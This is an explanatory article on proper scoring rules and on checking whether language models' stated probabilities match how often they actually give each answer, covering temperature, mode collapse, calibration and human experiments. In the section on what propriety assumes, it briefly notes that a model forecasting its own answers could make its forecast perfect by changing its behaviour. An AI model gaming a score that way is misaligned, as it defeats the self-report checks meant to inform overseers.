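# Proper scoring rules and whether language models' stated weights match their own sampling frequencies

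## Stated weights, sampling frequencies and what each could be compared with

A large language model writes text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations and adding one piece at a time. It can also state probabilities in the text it writes. For example, a user might ask for five possible answers to a question and a probability for each. Each probability the model writes is a *stated weight*, which many papers call a "verbalised probability". The user can then send the model the question alone a few hundred times and count the replies. An answer's *sampling frequency* is the share of those independent runs, with a fixed prompt and fixed settings, in which the model gives that answer.

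Decision theorists, economists and specialists in questioning experts have methods for obtaining probabilities from people and grading them afterwards. They mainly use *proper scoring rules*, formulas that compare a stated probability with what happened and give the best expected score to an honest report. The methods carry over to language models, but they all need something to grade the probability against. A weather forecast can be compared with the weather, but it is less obvious what to compare a language model's stated probability with.

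Suppose a user asks a model to name a colour, and over many runs it answers red 70% of the time, blue 20% and green 10%. This request for one answer is the *direct prompt*. When the user instead asks for the possible answers with a probability for each, the same model writes red 0.4, blue 0.3 and green 0.3. Whether those weights are wrong depends on what they describe.

### Tokens, samplers and temperature

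A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them, and a separate piece of software called the sampler picks one. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) pictures this as a dart thrown at a random point on a line of length 1. The line is cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. The sampler adds the token the dart hits to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the process repeats. Because the dart's position is random, all the information about language is in the lengths of the pieces.

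Before throwing, the sampler can change the lengths. The commonest adjustment is *temperature*, written T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ_y p(y)^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. As T falls towards 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and as T grows, the tokens become equally likely. If red, blue and green are single tokens with frequencies of 70, 20 and 10% at T = 1, halving the temperature squares their probabilities to 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.54, gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Doubling the temperature to 2 takes square roots instead and gives 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 after the same kind of division. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. With a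 threshold of 0.9, green is never sampled, and red and blue appear in about 78% and 22% of runs.

So the weight for red that correctly describes the model's own answers could be 0.52, 0.70, 0.78 or 0.91. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) write in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that choosing a temperature "effectively means that a different language model is used".

The simple formula holds only for one-token answers. A model might start its answer with "dark" half the time and "green" the other half, and follow "dark" with "red" or "blue" equally often. It would then answer green in 50% of runs at any temperature above zero, because changing the temperature leaves even choices even. Applying the exponent to whole answers would wrongly predict 67% at half the temperature.

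A model may have no reliable way to take its sampling settings into account. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, lists temperature (from 0 to 2) and top-p as request fields separate from the messages, so the text the model reads need not mention them. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that a model has no direct access to its temperature and no training in detecting it. At most, it can try to infer the temperature from how wild its text is so far. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested this with four GPT and Gemini models of the time. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when told to write a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They distinguished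 low temperatures from high ones no better than chance, and no better than other models that read the same sentences. A user can put the temperature in the prompt, but the model would still need to have its frequencies at temperature 1 right and correctly calculate how the setting changes them.

A sampling frequency also depends on the wording of the direct prompt and on the rule for deciding which replies count as the same answer. "Name a colour" and "colour?" may draw different answers, and the rule has to settle whether "crimson" counts as red. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical illustration in which a model assigns probability 0.45 to the phrase "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". After a rewording that leaves the information unchanged, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase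 has changed, but the total for urgent care is still 0.60. A stated weight for "urgent review" would therefore have to change with the wording, while one for urgent care could stay the same.

With some current models, outsiders can estimate sampling frequencies only by running the model repeatedly and counting its answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra has no mode without reasoning. An estimate of 70% from 100 runs has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The model may also assign nearly all its probability to "red" after one passage of reasoning and nearly all to "blue" after another. The 70% then reflects how often its reasoning leads to "red", and no single token probability need be near 0.7.

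### Base models, post-training and mode collapse

The first and largest stage of training a language model fits it to a huge body of text and produces the *base model*. The base model's probabilities approximate how often a passage continues in a given way in that text. "High probability therefore means typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations, human preferences between answers, and automatic rewards. Post-trained models often give one typical answer when many would be acceptable. Researchers call this tendency *mode collapse*, after "mode", the statistical term for the most probable value.

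Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the collapse to the people who rate answers. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal marks for correctness, raters tended to find the more typical answer, meaning the one a base model gives higher probability, more helpful. In the paper's analysis of preference training on such ratings, α is the strength of the raters' bias and β is the strength of the penalty that holds the model close to its base. Among answers of equal real merit, the best policy under this training raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β and rescales them.

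This is the temperature formula again, with γ in place of 1/T. If γ were 2, a base model that outputs red, blue and green with probabilities 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 would become the model in the example, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The effect is the same as halving the temperature, even though the sampler is unchanged.

The derivation assumes that training reaches its optimum, and raters' bias cannot be the whole cause of the lost variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the openly published 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training on 15 tasks in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* The finished reasoning version kept 38% of the base model's variety in meaning, and the finished instruction-following version kept 34%. But the reasoning version had lost 62% while learning to imitate example answers, before any preference training,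 and preference training removed only another 4%. The examples came from two teacher models, which probably explains much of the earlier loss. Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When only correct answers were compared, 38% of the narrowing remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

Narrowing is not universal either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) defines collapse relative to the population that a model is supposed to represent. It computes the chance that two independent answers to one prompt coincide, which is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 in the colour example, and divides it by the same figure for the population. A ratio above 1 means that the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied. On social surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models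 had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 against human respondents. On programming problems, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some wrote more varied programs than people did. If a model's stated weights are flatter than its own sampling frequencies, they may therefore be closer to the human distribution than those frequencies are, or further from it.

### Four targets for one number

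A *target* is the distribution that a stated weight is compared with. The obvious target is the model's own behaviour, such as how often it would say "red" under the direct prompt. A weight might instead describe the base model or the text it learned from. It might also describe a distribution that the user names, such as the colours of balls in a bag or adults' answers to a survey, or give the chance that an answer is true.

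The table compares the stated weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 with several of these. The last column gives the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The row for the base model assumes that post-training sharpened its probabilities with γ = 2.

| Target | Red | Blue | Green | Distance from stated weights |
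|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Model's own answers, temperature 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Bag of 40 red, 30 blue and 30 green balls | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The weights match the bag perfectly, the base model fairly well and the model's own answers poorly. Something similar happens with real models. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities and averaged its weights over ten trials. The averages were close to how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, a large collection of the kind of text developers use for training. Direct prompting, however, kept producing California and Texas, so a weight for California that is about right for the text is far too low as a forecast of what the model will say. In their standard prompt, Zhang and colleagues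 request a "probability" for each response and mention "the full distribution", but they don't specify which distribution they mean. The prompt therefore doesn't determine which row of the table the weights should match.

Most research on the confidence of language models treats confidence as an estimate of how likely an answer is to be true. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for instance, the model is given a question with its own earlier answer and rates how likely that answer is to be correct, using one of ten grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain". *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that such ratings are often too high. That finding does not apply to weights meant as forecasts of the model's own output. Suppose a model names Edinburgh as the capital of Scotland in 90 runs out of 100 and Glasgow in the other ten. A weight of 0.9 for Edinburgh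 describes its output exactly but is too low as the probability that Edinburgh is the capital. If a model repeats a popular mistake in every run, it should give that answer a weight of 1 as a forecast of its output and a weight near 0 as the probability that the answer is true.

### Calibration, and why anyone would rely on a self-report

Stated weights are *calibrated* if the event happens in a fraction w of the cases given weight w. For example, of all the answers a model gives a 0.7 chance of being right, 70% should be right. If the weights instead forecast the model's own output, answers given a weight of 0.3 should appear, on average, in 30% of runs.

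Weights can be calibrated and still be wrong for every answer, because calibration only requires them to match frequencies on average. In the colour example, the model gives red a weight of 0.4 and blue and green 0.3 each, but answers with them in 70%, 20% and 10% of runs. Suppose a second prompt asks for a fruit. The model gives apple a weight of 0.4 and banana and cherry 0.3 each, but answers with them in 10%, 50% and 40% of runs. Over both prompts, answers with a weight of 0.3 have an average frequency of 30% and those with a weight of 0.4 have one of 40%, so the weights are perfectly calibrated even though all six are wrong. Such errors are hard to detect when weights are compared with the truth, because a factual question has a single right answer and calibration only shows up over many questions. They are easier to detect when weights are compared with the model's own output, since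 anyone can rerun one prompt until its frequencies are clear. A full standard for self-reports therefore has to check each prompt separately.

Asking a model for its weights could save the many runs needed to count its sampling frequencies. *Looking Inward* (2024), a study of models trained to predict their own behaviour, notes that to find out what a model does in a situation "one could simply run the model on that situation", but runs cost money and rare outputs need many of them. An answer that appears once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs to show up with 95% probability. If that answer is harmful, a reliable forecast would be worth having. Song and colleagues see self-reports as a possible tool for assessing a model's behaviour and safety, provided they are more reliable than what an outsider could learn with the same amount of computation or less. This condition is hard to meet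 for easy prompts. Ten one-word answers to the colour question cost little more than one list with weights, and counting them gives an estimate that is off by a total variation distance of about 0.14 on average, whereas the stated weights are off by 0.30.

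## How proper scoring rules work

Each run of the colour prompt produces one colour, so a single answer can't show the true frequencies of 70, 20 and 10%. A scoring formula therefore has to compare the stated weights, 0.4 for red and 0.3 each for blue and green, with that one colour. Weather services had the same problem long before language models existed, because one day's weather can't show whether a 70% forecast of rain was right.

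Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described how a bad scoring formula leads a weather forecaster to start "hedging", or reporting something other than what he expects, because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. The computer scientist John McCarthy took up the problem in 1956. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik that the first task was to find a payment rule under which a hired weatherman would give "his actual subjective probabilities".

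A *scoring rule* is a formula that takes the reported probabilities and the outcome and returns a number. Some papers write it as a reward, where higher is better, and others as a loss, where lower is better. Switching between the two only changes the sign. Written as a loss, L(p, i) is what the report p = (p_1, …, p_m) costs when outcome i occurs. The outcomes must exclude one another and cover every possibility, so a list of five candidate answers also needs an entry for "anything else". If the outcomes really occur with probabilities q, the expected loss from reporting p is

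L(p; q) = Σ_i q_i L(p, i)

The rule is *proper* if no report ever has a lower expected loss than the true distribution:

L(q; q) ≤ L(p; q) for all p and q

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if every report other than q has a higher expected loss than q. A rule that gives every report the same score is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives forecasters no reason to be honest. The *score gap*, L(p; q) − L(q; q), is the extra expected loss from reporting p instead of q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word "proper" to Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968 and the idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

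### The quadratic rule, and a proof

Brier's score counts the outcome that occurred as 1 and every other outcome as 0, then adds up the squared differences from the reported probabilities:

L(p, i) = (1 − p_i)² + Σ_{j≠i} p_j² = 1 − 2p_i + Σ_j p_j²

The original Brier score runs from 0, for certainty about the right outcome, to 2, for certainty about a wrong one. For yes/no questions, many later papers count only one of the two squared errors, which halves every score. A forecast of 50% then scores 0.25 instead of 0.5.

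If the model answers "red", the loss for its stated weights is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. If it answers "blue" or "green", the loss is 0.4² + 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.74. Red comes up in 70% of runs, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.60. An honest report of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.14 for red, 1.14 for blue and 1.34 for green, which averages 0.46. The honest report has a higher loss than the stated weights in the 30% of runs that end in blue or green, so the two reports have to be compared on their average loss, not on a single run.

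That honesty is always best under this rule takes a few lines of algebra. Because the q_i add up to 1, the expected loss is

L(p; q) = 1 − 2 Σ_i q_i p_i + Σ_j p_j²

Adding and subtracting Σ_j q_j² turns this into

L(p; q) = (1 − Σ_j q_j²) + Σ_j (p_j − q_j)²

The part in brackets depends only on how random the outcomes are, so the reporter can't change it. In the example it is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, which is also the chance that two independent runs give different colours. The rest is a sum of squares, which is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. The rule is therefore strictly proper, and the sum is the score gap. For the stated weights, the gap is 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.14, the difference between 0.60 and 0.46.

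Brier's argument uses the same algebra as this proof, with an average over occasions in place of the expectation. He pointed out that a forecaster who gives the same forecast on every occasion gets the best average score by giving the observed frequencies. In his table of ten forecasts, it rained three times, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, against 0.44 for a constant 20%. Border, in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, finds Brier's argument hard to follow and turns to Good, who used the logarithmic rule, for a proof that strictly proper rules exist.

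### Linear, logarithmic and spherical rules

The most natural scoring rule, the *linear rule*, rewards exaggeration. It gives the reporter a score equal to the probability that the report assigned to the actual outcome, or, as a loss, 1 − p_i. The expected score is Σ_i q_i p_i, so an honest report in the colour example has an expected score of 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, while a claim that red is certain has 0.70. Moving 0.01 of probability from blue to red loses 0.002 of expected score and gains 0.007, so the reporter does best by moving all the probability to red. Grading a yes/no forecast by its distance from the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, has the same fault, because that distance is the linear loss.

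The quadratic rule avoids this through the penalty term Σ_j p_j², which grows as a report becomes more concentrated. Moving a little probability from blue to red still brings a gain proportional to q_red − q_blue, but it also changes the penalty in proportion to p_red − p_blue. The gain and the change in penalty balance when the reported difference equals the true difference.

The *logarithmic rule* charges −ln p_i, where ln is the natural logarithm. Its score gap is

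Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory of how badly one distribution stands in for another. The gap can't be negative, because ln x is never more than x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Putting x = p_i / q_i and averaging shows that the gap is at least zero, and that it is zero only for p = q. For the stated weights it is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.20 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This sounds small, but it adds up over runs. If 100 runs give 70 reds, 20 blues and 10 greens, the honest weights make that sequence about 500 million times as probable as the stated weights do.

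Developers already use this rule in the first stage of training, when they fit a model to text by maximum likelihood. Gneiting and Raftery point out that maximum likelihood is a special case of optimising a proper score. In a language model, though, this training scores the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, not the numbers it writes in an answer to describe its own behaviour.

The *spherical rule* gives a score of p_i / √(Σ_j p_j²), which is the probability reported for the actual outcome divided by the length of the vector p. The expected score under q is the length of q times the cosine of the angle between p and q, so it is highest when the two vectors point the same way. Because the probabilities in each vector add up to 1, this happens only when p equals q.

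The table gives expected losses in the colour example for three reports: the honest one, the stated weights, and the claim that red is certain.

| Rule | Loss when outcome i occurs | Honest (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Stated weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | Certain red (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 − 2p_i + Σ_j p_j² | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Logarithmic | −ln p_i | 0.80 | 1.00 | infinite |
| Spherical | 1 − p_i / √(Σ_j p_j²) | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
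| Linear | 1 − p_i | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

The three proper rules all rank the honest report first, but they rank the other two reports differently. The quadratic rule scores them equally, the logarithmic rule scores the stated weights infinitely higher than certain red, and the spherical rule scores certain red higher. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, make the general point that proper rules all rank the perfect forecast first but can rank imperfect ones differently. Stated weights are nearly always imperfect, so the choice of rule can change which of two models or prompts scores better in a study.

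### Every proper rule comes from a convex function

One construction produces every proper scoring rule, including these. It is easiest to see with a yes/no question, such as whether the next answer will be red, and with scores written as rewards. If p is the stated probability of red, the quadratic reward in its halved form is −(1 − p)² if the answer is red and −p² if it isn't.

Each report fixes two rewards, one for each outcome. For example, reporting a 0.4 probability of red earns −0.36 if the answer is red and −0.16 otherwise. If the true probability of red is q, the expected reward is −0.36q − 0.16(1 − q), which is a straight line in q. Each possible report has its own line, and the highest line at any q gives the best expected reward obtainable there. Let G be the curve formed by the upper edge of these lines. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always *convex*, meaning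 that it never rises above the straight segment joining any two of its points. Under a proper rule, an honest report gets the best expected reward, so the line for report p is tangent to G at q = p and lies on or below it everywhere else.

The argument also runs backwards. Draw any convex curve G between 0 and 1 and take its tangent at p. The height of the tangent at q = 1 is the reward for a yes, and its height at q = 0 is the reward for a no:

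S(p, yes) = G(p) + (1 − p) G′(p)

S(p, no) = G(p) − p G′(p)

Here G′(p) is the slope of G at p. Since a convex curve is never below its tangents, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. For the quadratic rule, G(q) = q² − q, and the score gap is the vertical distance between the curve and the tangent. If the true probability is 0.7 and the report is 0.4, the curve at 0.7 is at −0.21 and the tangent drawn at 0.4 is at −0.30. The gap is 0.09, which is the square of the report's error, 0.3.

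If the curve has a straight stretch, all the reports along it share a tangent and get the same score. The rule is then proper but not strictly proper. An example is the *zero-one rule*, which gives a score of 1 if the outcome with the highest reported probability occurs and 0 otherwise. In the colour example, all three reports in the table have an expected score of 0.70 under this rule, because they all give red the highest probability.

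With more than two outcomes, planes replace lines. G(q) is then Σ_i q_i² − 1 for the quadratic rule, Σ_i q_i ln q_i for the logarithmic rule and √(Σ_i q_i²) for the spherical rule. Statisticians call the result the McCarthy–Savage theorem. McCarthy stated it in 1956 (without a proof, according to Border), and the mathematician Andrew Gleason later found an error affecting the case of two outcomes. Leonard Savage built a theory of subjective probability on proper scoring rules in 1971. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes how Hendrickson and Buehler extended the result from McCarthy's finite lists of outcomes to continuous quantities in 1971, and how Gneiting and Raftery extended it to general outcomes in 2007.

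With its sign reversed, the curve G measures how uncertain the outcome is. The best-known pairs, given by Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, are Shannon entropy with the logarithmic rule and Gini impurity with the quadratic rule. The 0.46 in the colour example is the Gini impurity. Because G is convex, learning something relevant before reporting never lowers the expected reward. If a model's reasoning nearly settles which colour it will name, a forecaster who reads the reasoning first can reduce the expected quadratic loss from 0.46 to almost 0. In his 1956 paper, McCarthy also asked how to pay the weatherman so that he would carry out the experiments the buyer would have chosen.

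Score gaps are not ordinary distances, and the logarithmic gap is not symmetric. It is 0.20 nats when the true frequencies are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the model reports 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but 0.23 nats when the two are swapped. Score gaps can also rank reports differently from total variation distance, which many studies of language models use. Against true frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a report of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has a total variation distance of 0.20 and a quadratic gap of 0.080. A report of (0.48, 0.31, 0.21) has a larger total variation distance, 0.22, but a smaller quadratic gap, about 0.073. For continuous quantities, Gneiting and Raftery cite a result by Robert Nau which implies that no proper rule ranks reports by total variation distance.

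### Calibration, resolution and base uncertainty

An average score mixes several things together. A model can score badly because its weights are wrong, because they fail to tell common answers from rare ones, or because the prompts have unpredictable answers. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated these for the quadratic rule. For yes/no events and the halved form of the score, suppose that n_k of N forecasts carried the weight w_k, that the event happened in a share f_k of those, and that it happened in a share f of all N. Then

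mean loss = Σ_k (n_k/N)(w_k − f_k)² − Σ_k (n_k/N)(f_k − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first sum, which meteorologists call *reliability*, measures miscalibration. The second, *resolution*, lowers the loss and is large when events given different weights occur at very different frequencies. The last term, the base uncertainty, is the same for every forecaster who faces the same events.

The split shows what is wrong with weights that are calibrated only on average, like those in the earlier example with a colour prompt and a fruit prompt. The results below treat each of the six answers as a yes/no event.

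| Report | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Stated weights | 0 | 0.002 | 0.222 | 0.220 |
| True frequencies | 0 | 0.049 | 0.222 | 0.173 |

All three reports are perfectly calibrated, but the stated weights are barely better than giving each answer a probability of one third. The entire score gap of 0.047 is due to lower resolution.

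Miscalibration is easier to repair than poor resolution. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier published, it rained on half of the occasions given a chance of 80% or more, and on 7% of those given less than 20%. Anyone who knows this can read the forecaster's "90%" as 50% and get a better forecast without any new information about the weather. The forecast specialists Zhu and Ebert note that this kind of statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but can't improve resolution. In the example with two prompts, the model gives one of green and banana in 10% of runs and the other in 50%, but both have a weight of 0.3, so any correction to 0.3 would give them the same new weight.

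Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every proper score splits in this way, and that a better-informed forecaster gains through the resolution term. But according to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score*, the score computed from a limited archive, unlike the expected score, makes recalibration look more helpful than it is.

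Base uncertainty also makes raw scores hard to compare across prompts. An honest report has an expected loss of 0.46 on the colour prompt and 0 on a prompt that always draws the same answer. Meteorologists adjust for such differences with a *skill score*, which measures how much of the possible improvement over a reference forecast the forecaster achieved. Brier's ten forecasts scored 0.19 and the constant forecast of 30% scored 0.42, so the ten forecasts had a skill score of (0.42 − 0.19)/0.42, or about 55%. But Gneiting and Raftery explain that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Murphy found that the advantage from hedging becomes negligible over many independent forecasts. The score gap avoids the problem by subtracting the honest report's loss, which a tester can estimate for a language model by rerunning the prompt.

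### Small probabilities and the choice of rule

The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ most on rare outcomes. Suppose that a model gives some answer in 1% of runs but reports 0.1%. In the halved quadratic score, the gap is 0.009² = 0.000081, the same as if the model reported 50.9% for an answer with a true frequency of 50%. Under the logarithmic rule, the gap is 0.014 nats for the rare answer and 0.00016 for the common one, so the first is nearly 90 times as large. If the model reports 0 for the rare answer, the quadratic gap rises only to 0.0001, but the expected logarithmic loss becomes infinite, because the answer still occurs in 1% of runs and −ln 0 is infinite.

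Mark Schervish explained the difference through decisions in 1989, in work that Gneiting and Raftery review. Some decisions depend on whether the probability of an event is above a threshold. For example, a farmer might cover the crop only if the chance of frost exceeds 10%. A wrong forecast does harm only if it puts the farmer on the wrong side of that threshold. Proper rules for yes/no events amount to averages over such decisions, and they differ in how much weight they give each threshold. The quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic rule weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

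A designer can choose other weights. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model under five rules: the three standard ones, one that concentrates on low probabilities, and one that concentrates on probabilities near 50%. The resulting forecasters differed in calibration and in the probabilities they used, even though an honest report is the best one under every rule.

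The quadratic rule barely penalizes errors about rare harmful outputs. If a model produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 runs and reports that it never does, the halved quadratic gap is one hundred-millionth. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty when that answer appears, which outweighs any number of good reports. Researchers often cap the penalty for this reason. Turtel and colleagues raised every probability below 0.001 to 0.001, which limits the logarithmic loss to about 6.9. Under such a cap, reports of 0, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 all get the same score, so the rule is no longer strictly proper for the outputs that might matter most in a safety test.

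The logarithmic penalty also doesn't depend on how a report divides probability among the outcomes that didn't occur. If the answer is red, reports of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6, 0) both receive a logarithmic penalty of 0.92, while their quadratic penalties are 0.54 and 0.72. With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule and its rescaled versions are the only proper rules that depend solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

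None of these rules gives credit for a near miss, which matters if the answers are numbers. When the answer is 7, they penalize certainty about 8 as much as certainty about 1. The *continuous ranked probability score* gives credit for near misses by adding up quadratic losses over the yes/no questions "is the answer at most 1?", "is it at most 2?" and so on. If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, the score equals that number's distance from the right answer, so the penalty is 1 for a forecast of 8 and 6 for a forecast of 1.

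### What propriety assumes

Using a proper scoring rule for measurement requires few assumptions. The proofs need a report p and outcomes that occur with probabilities q, but nothing about beliefs or motives. A user can therefore collect a model's stated weights once, score them against separate runs of the direct prompt, and estimate the score gap, even if nothing inside the model represents its own frequencies.

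Using a scoring rule to get honest reports requires two further assumptions. The first is that the reporter has a probability to report. A model might write 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 because lists in its training text often look like that, in which case it has no truer number to give. The second is that the reporter wants a good score. Border states the usual assumption that the expert cares only about the expected score, but a model asked for weights in an ordinary chat receives no score.

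Even a reporter who wants a good score may care about how much it varies as well as its average. Under the quadratic rule, the loss in the colour example ranges from 0.14 to 1.34 for the honest report, but is either 0.54 or 0.74 for the stated weights. Someone who dislikes risk might accept the higher average loss for the narrower range, which is one reason the incentive often fails with people. A payer who knows exactly how the reporter values money can adjust the payments to cancel this effect, but payers rarely know that.

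Finally, the reporter must be unable to influence the event. A weather forecaster can't change whether it rains, but a model that forecasts its own answers may be able to change them. If it always answered "red" and gave "red" a weight of 1, its expected loss would fall from 0.46 to 0.

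## Laboratory tests of scoring rules with people

Experimental economists have tested whether paying people by a proper scoring rule gets them to report probabilities honestly. The economists usually use dice or urns and tell participants the true probability, so that they can check whether each report is honest. Many people report the true probability, but the payments lead others to report something closer to one half, and showing people the exact payments can make this worse.

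### Why a cautious person reports closer to one half

Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, paid participants in points under the quadratic rule and gave them a table of the payments. Here are three of its rows, with the average payment when the event has an 80% chance.

| Report | Points if the event happens | Points if it doesn't | Average at a true probability of 80% |
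|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9,600 | 3,600 | 8,400 |
| 70% | 9,100 | 5,100 | 8,300 |
| 50% | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |

The honest report has the highest average score, but reporting 70% instead lowers the average by only 100 points and cuts the difference between the two outcomes from 6,000 points to 4,000. A *risk-averse* person, who accepts a lower average in return for a smaller spread, may prefer the 70% report. Suppose someone values a score at its square root, so that each extra point matters less than the last. The honest report is then worth 0.8 × √9,600 + 0.2 × √3,600, or 90.4, while the 70% report is worth 90.6. This person's best report is about 74%.

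Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, proved that risk-averse people report too high a probability for unlikely events and too low a probability for likely ones. This holds under every proper rule for yes/no events that pays the same for both outcomes at a report of 50%, including the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules. The more risk-averse people are, the larger these errors are.

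Experimenters often keep payments small to try to avoid this, but smaller payments don't reliably help. The best report for the reporter with square-root utility is 74% whether a point is worth a cent or a dollar. The size of the payments matters only for people whose relative risk aversion changes as the sums grow.

### Stakes and hedging

People who gain or lose from the event itself, such as employees forecasting whether their own project will finish on time, have a further reason to misreport. Suppose the person in the example also gets a bonus of 5,000 points if the event happens. A low report then insures against missing the bonus, because it earns more if the event doesn't happen. A report of 25% earns 4,375 points if the event happens and 9,375 if it doesn't, so the total with the bonus is 9,375 either way. The safe report is now 25% instead of 50%, and the square-root reporter who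 believes 80% does best by reporting about 70%.

*Hedging*, using one decision to offset the risk in another, can make a report useless if the person can also bet on the event. Under any proper rule, raising the report q slightly adds money if the event happens and takes money away if it doesn't, in the ratio (1 − q) to q. Raising the stake on a bet that profits k for each point staked does the same in the ratio k to 1. If these ratios differ, the person can adjust the report and the bet together and come out ahead whatever happens. This stops being possible when (1 − q)/q = k, so the person reports 1/(1 + k), which depends on the bet's odds and not on how likely they think the event is.

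The person's belief doesn't appear in that formula. It affects only the size of the bet, as long as the person wants to stake some but not all of the available money. If the square-root reporter has 5,000 points to bet with at even odds, they report exactly 50% for every belief from 50% to about 60%.

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions in 2009 with 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. Each participant chose payments generated by the quadratic rule for 30 events, which depended on the roll of two ten-sided dice and had true probabilities from 3% to 90%. In the control group, where the highest possible payment was 4,000 CFA francs (about $9), the reported probabilities were biased towards one half, as expected.

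The pull was stronger in a group with payments ten times as large, where the top prize was slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary. Other participants received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. They gave lower probabilities than the control group for most events with a true chance above 25%, especially with the larger bonus. Participants who could bet on the event staked more on likely events while reporting lower probabilities for them. The effects of stakes and hedging went in the predicted direction but were smaller than the theory implied.

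Risk aversion can't explain all of these results. Participants saw the same probabilities described in different ways. For example, a 25% chance could be "a number from 1 to 25" on a scale of 1 to 100, or a total of 2 to 6 on the two dice. The payments and the true chance were the same, but reports were closer to one half for the totals, which are harder to work out. So some of the pull toward one half probably comes from people's uncertainty about the probability itself.

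### Correcting reports and paying in lottery tickets

One remedy is to measure the distortion and correct for it. In *A truth serum for non-bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) first had participants respond to events with known probabilities, which gave a curve for each person linking true probabilities to reports. They then asked about the event of interest and used the curve to convert each report into the belief behind it. The method doesn't require a theory of why a person shades reports, so it also works for people who overweight small probabilities. But a curve measured with known odds doesn't capture a dislike of unknown odds, so that dislike still affects the corrected reports. Offerman and colleagues see the method as a way to measure that dislike as well.

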